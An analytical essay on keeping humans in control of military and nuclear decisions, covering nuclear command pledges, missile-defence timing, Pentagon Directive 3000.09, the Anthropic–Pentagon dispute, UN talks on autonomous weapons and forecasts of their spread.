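US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, has rejected letting machines make launch decisions but welcomes AI for other uses. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has promised to "maintain a human-in-the-loop for decision-making" (Puresource News). At the command's 2026 symposium, Correll listed integrating AI among its modernisation tasks (Salem, *STRATCOM*).

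Other officials have left more room for automation. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want people "in or at least on the loop". A person on the loop would have to stop a nuclear launch that a machine had already begun. But the officials also say that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, so they may have been referring to supporting tasks.

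A human deciding whether to retaliate may also rely on software's assessment of the situation. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan, a retired general, says this may be more dangerous than giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons. He worries that AI will speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe, including through conventional systems outside nuclear command. If target-ranking software in a conventional war leads to a mistaken strike on a nuclear command post, the other side's president may have to decide whether to retaliate, even though no software had authority over nuclear weapons.

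Borrie compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. The weights are early warning and weapons launch, both highly automated, and the bar between them is human assessment and decision. Automation can shorten the bar from both ends until a president has only a few minutes and a list of prepared options.

### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 US official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024). That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*,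 Shanahan (2025) sees the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

The Lima wording is narrower, since it covers the decision but not the information behind it. The semi-automatic version of Perimeter would arguably satisfy it, because three officers would make the final decision.

In April 2023, four members of the U.S. Congress from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have written the Pentagon's human-in-the-loop policy into law, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. That Congress did not pass it as a separate law. The defence act for fiscal 2025 instead contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

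China's newest commitment is broader but vaguer. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). If the agreement covered every military decision, it would rule out the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, so the leaders presumably meant something narrower.

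Russia does not appear to have joined any of these statements. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves for the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, but does not explain how Perimeter fits with this rule.

None of the promises is a treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that governments have disavowed machine launch decisions fairly easily but have not formally renounced them. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), governments also lack agreed definitions, rules and ways to hold anyone accountable. The promises are as hard to verify as limits on autonomous weapons, because a government could change its launch software the day after an inspection.

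### Three minutes to stop a missile

Missile defence is more likely to be automated than retaliation, because firing an interceptor does not commit a country to nuclear war and waiting can make the defence useless. The time pressure is worst in the boost phase, while the missile's engines are still burning. This lasts about three minutes for a solid-fuel missile and up to five for a liquid-fuel one. During this phase, the missile is bright and slow and has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

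Suppose sensors need 45 seconds to detect a launch and calculate the missile's path. For a solid-fuel missile, that leaves 135 seconds for the decision and the interceptor's flight. An interceptor in orbit that averages 4 kilometres per second could reach a missile 540 kilometres away if nobody had to approve the shot. If a person took 30 seconds to approve it, the interceptor's reach would fall to 420 kilometres.

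Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are in the wrong place at any moment. The minimum number needed to keep one within reach is roughly the Earth's surface area, 510 million square kilometres, divided by the area one interceptor covers.

| Time for a human decision | Solid-fuel missile, 180-second burn | Liquid-fuel missile, 300-second burn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 km reach, 560 interceptors | 1,020 km reach, 160 interceptors |
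| 30 seconds | 420 km, 920 interceptors | 900 km, 200 interceptors |
| 60 seconds | 300 km, 1,800 interceptors | 780 km, 270 interceptors |

A thirty-second delay for human approval therefore increases the number of interceptors needed against a solid-fuel missile by about 65 percent, and a one-minute delay more than triples it. Human approval is physically possible, but a government could need hundreds of extra satellites for each missile it wants to be able to stop. The real numbers would be higher because interceptors need time to accelerate and descend. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 2025 American Physical Society study, estimated that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 per missile.

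The United States may build such a system as part of Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump ordered in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes two stages. The first, due by 2028, connects existing defences to protect against decapitation and against attacks by smaller states. The second, due by 2035, depends on new technology. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for orbiting interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a shield that fully meets Trump's order.

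Golden Dome's first large tests focused on command software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Existing American defences against long-range missiles hit warheads later in flight, in space, when people have several minutes to approve a shot. Only the orbiting interceptors would create strong pressure to remove that approval, and Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the constellation does not yet exist.

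An automatic boost-phase shot would be a decision about a single target, like the automatic firing of a ship's gun, but a mistake could be far more serious. The software would have seconds to distinguish an attack from a missile test or a space launch. If it destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying astronauts, China might treat this as an act of war. Designers could reduce the risk by launching the interceptor automatically and giving a person another minute to call it off, though this would waste some interceptors. They could also limit automatic fire to crises, but that is when people would be most likely to expect an attack and least likely to question the software.

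If Golden Dome protected American leaders from a surprise attack, they would have less need for a dead hand. But it could deepen the fear of American missile defence that motivated Poseidon, and lead Russia or China to automate their own response so they could launch sooner. Borrie connects the Soviet Dead Hand, Perimeter, to similar fears about President Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans. Those plans date from 1983, nine years after work on Perimeter began, so they can't have prompted it, though they may have strengthened the case for finishing it.

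## Do laws and policies keep authority in human hands?

Several nuclear powers have promised that people will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. The rules for other weapons are looser. The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a gun that fires at missiles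 over open sea needs less supervision than a drone that looks for trucks in a town.

### The senior review

The directive's main check is a review by senior officials. Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks them without human approval. Before formal development begins, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. They consider, among other things, whether the drone will stay within the intended area and time, whether its operators will understand it, and how the Army will test it. Senior officials review the drone again before the Army can field it, and lawyers examine it at both stages. If the Army later substantially changes the software or the type of target, the drone may need another review.

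The directive exempts many weapons from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it, and neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. These exemptions cover the usual defensive uses of Phalanx and Patriot. The directive doesn't apply to mines at all, so the Hammerhead torpedo mine presumably doesn't need senior review either.

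The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, though not the legal one, when there is an urgent military need. This makes sense because a review that takes a year can't help soldiers under attack. But it also lets commanders skip the review during emergencies, when they most want to delegate.

The Pentagon has not publicly named any weapon that has passed the senior review. In November 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether any was under assessment. Officials may have approved weapons in secret, or developers may have avoided the review by requiring a person's approval in the design. Anduril's Altius drones illustrate such a design. They can recognise and track targets themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must decide whether to attack. That puts the operator in the loop, although the company has marketed the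 drones as having an operator on the loop. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out.

### An overdue revision and a draft law

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

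The deadline was 3 September. Three months later no revised directive appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon will loosen the rules, tighten them or mainly clarify the definitions. Just Security recommends that the update specify how narrowly an operator must describe a group of targets before a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. If "any armoured vehicle in this valley" counted as a specific group, the Army's drone could be exempt from the senior review without any change to its software.

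The Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking Congress. Yearly reviews would help the directive keep up with the technology, but they would also give officials a regular chance to remove any rule that had become inconvenient.

A law would be harder to change than the directive. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would write the human-judgment standard and the review process into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes requirements well beyond the directive's vague phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These reports could be valuable even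 if most stayed secret, because Patriot's near misses in 1991 produced only anecdotes.

The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and would create a command for robotics, similar to one Hegseth announced that September. It would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. It would also ban machines from making nuclear launch decisions, a matter on which Congress has so far adopted only a statement of policy. The text largely follows a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted, which improves its chances of becoming law. But the full Senate and the House must still pass the same text, and the president must sign it.

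Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to speed up other approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten the process of buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. Many of these weapons would fall under the directive's exemption for defensive systems anyway.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude, which was already part of the Maven targeting system, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

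Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. Pentagon officials replied that the law and their own policies already set the limits, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

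The Pentagon had a reasonable objection to Anthropic having a veto, since nobody elected the company and officers in the middle of a war can't wait for a supplier to interpret its terms of use. But Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the government had set for itself. Directive 3000.09, one of the policies the Pentagon relied on, permits fully autonomous weapons after a review that the deputy secretary can waive.

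When Anthropic refused to give way by a deadline of 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under another law. Both rulings were provisional and did not settle whether a supplier may set such limits.

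OpenAI's quick agreement shows how little one company can do alone when the Pentagon has other suppliers. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's condition, that would not have settled whether military autonomy will move beyond tactical weapons. Claude's reported target suggestions in the war with Iran did not break Anthropic's rule on weapons, because people still approved the strikes.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

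States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Its 128 members include all the main military powers. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last agreed on one in 2003.

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the CCW's group of experts agreed on a non-binding text that could become the basis of an instrument. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

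Some countries, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text in the final days. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what they removed, including references to design and development and to whether a weapon is predictable and its actions traceable. A rule that covers only use would let a country build a weapon with an autonomous mode and switch it on during a war. And if nobody can trace why a drone struck a bus, it is hard to establish whether the weapon or its operator was at fault.

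Most countries want to go further. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining. Support has been high for years. *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counts 164 votes for the first resolution on the subject. The coalition counted 161 in 2024. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2026 one, which asked for more. These resolutions put pressure on governments but don't bind them.

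The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step on autonomous weapons. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, had proposed 15 days of negotiations a year and a draft protocol by 2028. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports that Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, however, regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). The committee and the UN secretary-general had called for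 a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

The four countries that matter most here have different positions:

- **The United States** prefers voluntary norms. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate praised the experts' text but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript.
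- **Russia** told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to choose how.
- **China** supports developing rules by consensus. In 2022 it proposed banning a category of "unacceptable" weapons that includes only those that nobody can stop once activated and that learn by themselves, among other conditions. Hardly any existing weapon would qualify.
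- **Ukraine** officially backs a human role in the use of force, though it has considered looser rules at home.

Russia and the United States voted against the October resolution. China and Ukraine did not.

### Would a treaty without the great powers help?

No country has a veto outside the CCW, so countries that want a treaty could negotiate one there. At the September meeting, Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also opposed moving them out of the CCW.

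The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is the best precedent, and it provides evidence for both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet most countries gave up these mines and destroyed tens of millions of them, and the ban lasted well in countries that felt safe. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they expected to need mines against Russia, and Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations.

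A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to enforce than the mine ban, because autonomy can be just a software setting. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputed this, and outsiders have never established whether a person or the drone chose the targets. If a treaty had banned such attacks, its members would have had the same dispute over whether anyone had broken it.

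### Rules for weapons, not campaigns

These rules mostly concern the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target. Software that plans a campaign can fall outside them as long as a person formally orders each attack.

Two sets of rules are broader than the directive. The first, the law of armed conflict, applies to every attack, whoever or whatever planned it. It requires people to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military and to weigh the expected harm to civilians. A headquarters that accepted a thousand targets from software without checking any of them could therefore break the law even if the directive didn't cover that software. But if airfields and bridges are both legal targets, the law leaves the choice between them open. The second is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It covers software that supports decisions at every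 level, but it is voluntary, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

| Rule | What it covers | Would it limit software that plans a campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | American weapons that select and engage targets | Probably not, if people order the attacks |
| Senate draft | Autonomous weapons and some other military AI | Perhaps, through records and the power to intervene |
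| Anthropic's condition | Claude in fully autonomous weapons | No |
| Experts' text at the UN | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not directly |
| Law of armed conflict | All attacks | It limits the targets, but not their order or purpose |
| 2023 declaration | All military AI | Yes, but only voluntarily |

### Do the rules slow anything down?

The directive seems to have made some difference. A developer can avoid a difficult review by requiring an operator's approval, and an officer who wants to remove that requirement has to justify this to senior officials. But requiring approval can also have military advantages, so it is hard to tell how much the directive contributed.

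There is better evidence that rules adapt to what armed forces already do. The Pentagon's 2012 directive exempted the kinds of defensive weapons that American forces had used for decades. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon now anticipates people on the loop instead of in it. In international talks, the United States and Russia have used the consensus rule to avoid binding limits on weapons they may want later. Armed forces will probably follow rules that barely restrict them and seek exemptions from rules they expect would lose them a battle.

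Almost no rules restrict the use of software in campaign planning, so commanders have little need for exemptions. Congress could extend the Senate draft's record-keeping requirement to headquarters. Staff would then have to record who set the software's priorities, which plans the software discarded, and how long officers spent on the plans they approved. If an air force bombed the wrong bridges for a month, investigators could at least find out whether anyone had chosen those targets.

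## When do officials and experts expect autonomous weapons to dominate?

If laws and policies mostly adapt to what armed forces want, the pace of change depends more on technology, money and war. Officials and experts have been predicting that pace for at least 26 years, and several of their deadlines have passed. Their predictions don't all describe the same change. Someone who expects robots to dominate a battlefield may only mean that most vehicles there will have no crew, even if a person steers every one remotely.

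### American goals for 2010 and 2015

In October 2000 the U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 106-398*, set the armed forces two goals for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". A third of the "deep strike" aircraft fleet was to be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. Congress defined both fleets narrowly. The deep strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, plus at least 30 uncrewed aircraft able to get through working air defences. The ground vehicles were those the Army would buy through one programme, the Future Combat System.

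The Pentagon missed both goals. It ended its main programme for uncrewed combat aircraft in 2006 and retired the F-117 in 2008. Only 20 B-2s were left in 2010, so ten uncrewed bombers would have made up a third of the fleet, but the Air Force had none. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat System's vehicles, so the ground fleet Congress had in mind never existed.

A looser definition would have changed the result, because by 2012 drones made up roughly a third or more of all American military aircraft, though most were small scouts that soldiers launch by hand. Under either definition, Congress counted remotely controlled machines, so meeting its goal would not have shown that any machine had the authority to engage targets.

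In 2005 the Pentagon published a plan for uncrewed aircraft up to 2030. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005), it forecast that within two decades some would be "near-sentient robots" able to carry out long-range strikes and even air-to-air combat. The Air Force's new fighter drones fired their first air-to-air missiles in 2026, and a person still decides when they release a weapon. The forecast was only slightly early about uncrewed aircraft with air-to-air missiles, but far too early about their independence.

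### Russia's 30 percent

Sources describe Russia's best-known goal differently. According to a January 2016 post on the blog The Dragon's Tales, *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic*, remotely controlled and robotic platforms were to provide about 30 percent of "Russian combat power" by 2025. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, cites a 2017 forecast in a Russian army journal that robots would make up 30 percent of the army's weaponry and hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) describes the aim as "robotizing" 30 percent of military equipment.

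If only ground equipment counts, Russia almost certainly fell short of 30 percent. An army with 10,000 crewed tanks, armoured vehicles and guns would need about 4,300 ground robots for robots to make up 30 percent of the total. TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025) reports that Russian forces received "several hundred" in 2024. If that meant 500, they would make up less than 5 percent of such an army's equipment. Bendett's *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* (2018) recounts that Sergei Shoigu, then the defence minister, said in March 2018 that serial production of combat robots might start that year. But Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) describes military robots in Russia before 2022 as largely a propaganda topic.

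Russia easily passed 30 percent if the measure is use in combat. In September 2025 Shoigu's successor, Andrei Belousov, said that up to 80 percent of fire missions in Ukraine involve uncrewed systems, according to China Daily (2025). People steered or aimed nearly all of those drones. According to Thomas, Russian analysts wrote in 2019 that only a human could decide when a ground robot opens fire.

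Russian writers also thought the United States had a similar goal. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Russian expert who wrote that American forces expected robots to make up 30 percent of their combat vehicles by 2030. Army Recognition, a defence news site, reported that a Russian military weekly gave 2025 as the date for American ground forces. Both claims may be distorted versions of the goal that Congress set in 2000 and the Pentagon missed. Allik and colleagues find that Russia's robot programmes owe much to its fear of falling behind. A bad forecast can therefore feed a rivalry in which each side delegates decisions to machines because it expects the other to.

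### "Years, not decades"

In July 2015, AI researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They wrote that deploying weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention would be feasible "within years, not decades". They gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria, but did not count drones as autonomous weapons if people make all the targeting decisions.

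The researchers were right about feasibility. Nine years later, Ukraine apparently tested quadcopters of this kind, and by late 2025 Russia was using V2U drones with no link to an operator. But the forecast was easy because Israel's Harpy had met the letter's general definition for decades, though a cheap weapon that recognises its target by sight was new.

The letter also contained a bolder, undated forecast that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap and everywhere. That has not happened yet, though the parts are now cheap enough. In February 2025 the German company Helsing announced 6,000 HX-2 drones for Ukraine that could search for and engage targets without a signal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy*. That is the maker's description of what the drones can do,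 and it doesn't show how many have attacked a target that no person chose.

### A forecast that Ukraine roughly met

In early 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry set a target of sending 15,000 ground robots to the front that year. Volokita (2025) reports in *Ukrainian troops to receive 15,000 robots in 2025* that the ministry signed six contracts worth 100 million hryvnias in the second half of 2024 and 31 contracts worth 6 billion hryvnias in the first quarter of 2025.

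Ukraine seems to have come close to its 2025 target for ground robots. The Public's *The robot revolution* cites a Politico report of around 15,000 deliveries over a year. Khomenko (2026), in *Ukraine moves to replace frontline soldiers with 25,000 ground robots*, implies about 12,500 for 2025, or 83 percent of the target. Either figure is much better than the result of Replicator, the Pentagon programme that delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. The Ukrainian ministry had already signed contracts when it announced the target, and it was buying fairly simple machines that people steer.

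### What people expect now

Most current near-term forecasts come from Ukraine. Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expected that by 2027 people would lose part or all of their role in decisions to attack. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, expected real combat robots within a decade. A year later, the drone developer Walrus told Euromaidan Press to expect, within 18 months, wider use of weapons that find and strike their own targets. Ukraine's Third Army Corps plans to replace about one in three infantry roles with uncrewed systems by the end of 2027, according to another Euromaidan Press article.

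In September 2026 the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reported a warning from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, that humanity is gradually losing control of AI in combat and that autonomous drones are becoming a "plague of the third millennium". He gave no date. Robert Tollast, a researcher at a British defence institute, called combat between robots "a matter of time" in RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026).

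American forecasts extend further into the future. In July 2024 Mark Milley, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed that a quarter to a third of the US military would be robotic in 10 to 15 years. That summer he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that increasingly autonomous weapons and powerful algorithms would dominate future wars.

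China's armed forces use the word "intelligentized" for warfare that uses AI throughout sensors, weapons and command. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in 2020 the Communist Party's leaders called for faster progress towards it. The armed forces have general modernisation goals for 2027 and 2035, and aim to be "world-class" by mid-century. None of these goals specifies what share of weapons or decisions machines should control.

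| Who and when | What they expect | Deadline | Kind of claim | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaluzhnyi, 2025 | People "fully or partially removed" from decisions to attack | 2027 | Autonomous in attack | Wants Ukraine to win the technology race |
| Walrus, April 2026 | "Increasing adoption" of weapons that find their own targets | October 2027 | Autonomous in attack | Develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard |
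| Budanov, 2025 | Real combat robots | 2035 | Unclear | Led an agency that uses drones |
| Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, April 2026 | Contracts for 25,000 ground robots | June 2026; result unclear | Uncrewed | Has to answer for the result |
| Third Army Corps, 2026 | Uncrewed systems in about a third of infantry roles | End of 2027 | Uncrewed | Needs to save soldiers |
| Brovdi, September 2026 | Humanity gradually loses control of AI in combat | None | Autonomous in attack, perhaps in command | Commands the drone forces |
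| Tollast, May 2026 | Robots fight robots | None | Uncrewed | None obvious |
| Milley, July 2024 | A quarter to a third of the US military is robotic | 2034 to 2039 | Uncrewed | Wants faster military reform |
| Milley and Schmidt, 2024 | Increasingly autonomous weapons and algorithms dominate wars | None | Autonomous in attack | Schmidt has funded military drones |
| China's leaders, 2020 | Faster progress towards "intelligentized" forces | Stages in 2027 and 2035 | Unclear, but includes command | Set and judge their own goal |

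People can still make every decision in an *uncrewed* force. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this Ukraine's first fully unmanned operation, but people steered all the machines remotely. CSIS also found that Ukrainian forces use "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, so a Ukrainian forecast about autonomous systems may only be about uncrewed ones.

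A drone that is *autonomous in flight* steers itself but doesn't choose what to hit. Lyuba Shipovich, who leads a Ukrainian group that trains drone crews, said that AI in Operation Spiderweb mainly stabilised the drones and supported their operators. A weapon that is *autonomous in attack* chooses its own target, while software that is *autonomous in command* would decide which targets to attack in a campaign. Milley's prediction could come true by 2039 even if no machine chooses a target.

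### Three forecasts that could turn out false

Several of these predictions could hardly fail. Zaluzhnyi's would come true if software "partially" replaced people in decisions to attack, which the V2U arguably already does. For Walrus's forecast, an increase from 50 drones a month to 60 would be enough. Forecasting platforms, where people put probabilities on future events, avoid this problem by fixing a date and a test in advance. Here are three of the forecasts in that form:

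- **Zaluzhnyi:** In at least one month before 31 December 2027, weapons that chose their own targets carried out at least 10 percent of Russia's or Ukraine's drone attacks. Terminal guidance towards a target that a person picked does not count.
- **Milley:** On 1 July 2039, at least 25 percent of the US military's aircraft, vessels and combat vehicles weighing over 500 kilograms have no crew on board.
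- **Autonomous command in China:** By 31 December 2035, China's armed forces have carried out a change to a campaign's priorities that software made and no person approved.

The numbers are all somewhat arbitrary, but changing them could change whether a forecast has come true. Without the weight limit, Milley's forecast might already have been true when he made it, because of American scout drones. Zaluzhnyi's might already be true if the threshold were 1 percent instead of 10, depending on how many V2Us Russia has used.

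Each kind of claim is also harder to verify than the last. Anyone with the inventory could count uncrewed vehicles. Investigators need wreckage or software to find out whether a drone chose its own target. They would need headquarters records to find out whether a person approved a change to a Chinese campaign plan, and China is unlikely to publish those.

### Why some forecasts came too early

Slow procurement is the simplest explanation for the American failures. An internal Pentagon study from 2017, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that a new system takes an average of 91 months to go from the first comparison of options to initial use. Uncrewed bombers would probably have taken longer than average. Even an average programme, started when Congress set its goals in October 2000, would have delivered the first ones in May 2008, leaving less than three years to make them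 a third of the fleet.

Forecasters also underestimated how hard it is to recognise a target outside a demonstration. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that trees confused the target-recognition software and that it mistook shiny puddles for vehicles. He said the software was most useful when a target was already burning.

The first wave of AI guidance in Ukraine failed partly because of a lack of training and poor setup, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics. He says that units began using AI guidance widely in March 2024, but another company then sold cheap kits without training, units set them up badly, and by June few soldiers wanted them. Sakharchuk has an interest in this explanation because he supplies better-supported systems, but it fits units' reluctance to pay for upgrades that had disappointed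 them.

Many forecasts are also partly promises or appeals for money. Congress wanted to push the Pentagon, and Zaluzhnyi wants Ukraine to hurry. Forecasters with such motives may not expect exactly what they announce, so treating their deadlines as expert estimates makes experts look more overconfident than they are.

### Why cautious forecasts failed too

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2018) reported that most analysts thought AI capable of intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks was unlikely for "decades or longer". Eight years later, a single language model can write software, summarise a treaty and draft orders for a corps. Language models still make mistakes, but they largely have the broad ability that those analysts expected to take decades.

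AI researchers as a group were also surprised. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Such surveys forecast machines' abilities, so they are of limited use in predicting what generals will let machines do.

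Other cautious forecasts also went out of date quickly. In 2025 Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, expected the direct effect of AI on the battlefield to stay "minimal" for Ukraine. This was reasonable, since fibre-optic drones were then working much better than AI guidance. But by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using drones that can steer themselves into a target, a technology that would have looked like a failure in June 2024.

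Russia changed even faster. Its first armed drone entered service only in late 2020, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. Less than five years later, Belousov claimed that uncrewed systems carried out up to 80 percent of fire missions. The army had found a use for cheap drones, but it lost huge numbers of them and had to replace them immediately, so it had no time for a procurement process like the Pentagon's.

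Past hardware delays are a less reliable guide to how soon software will arrive. Project Maven fielded a prototype in combat eight months after the Pentagon created the project in 2017, while the average new system took more than seven years. Giving software more authority can be faster still if the program is already running and an officer only has to remove an approval step. A forecaster who added ten years to every date because Congress's goals were missed would probably predict too late a date for planning software.

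### Hardly anyone forecasts machine command

None of the ten forecasts in the table concerns retaliation. Horowitz worries that weak nuclear powers might automate retaliation, but has not predicted when this might happen. Brovdi's warning may extend to command, and China's goals include it, but neither specifies which decisions machines would take over. The forecasts from 2000, 2005 and 2015 were also about vehicles and weapons.

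The clearest forecast about command comes from Chinese military writers. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American analyst of China's armed forces, reported that some of them expect combat to become too fast for human minds, forcing people to leave decisions to machines. They gave no firm date. Other officers may disagree, and the Congressional Research Service notes that China's military may resist both autonomous systems and AI-generated decisions because of its culture of central command and distrust of subordinates.

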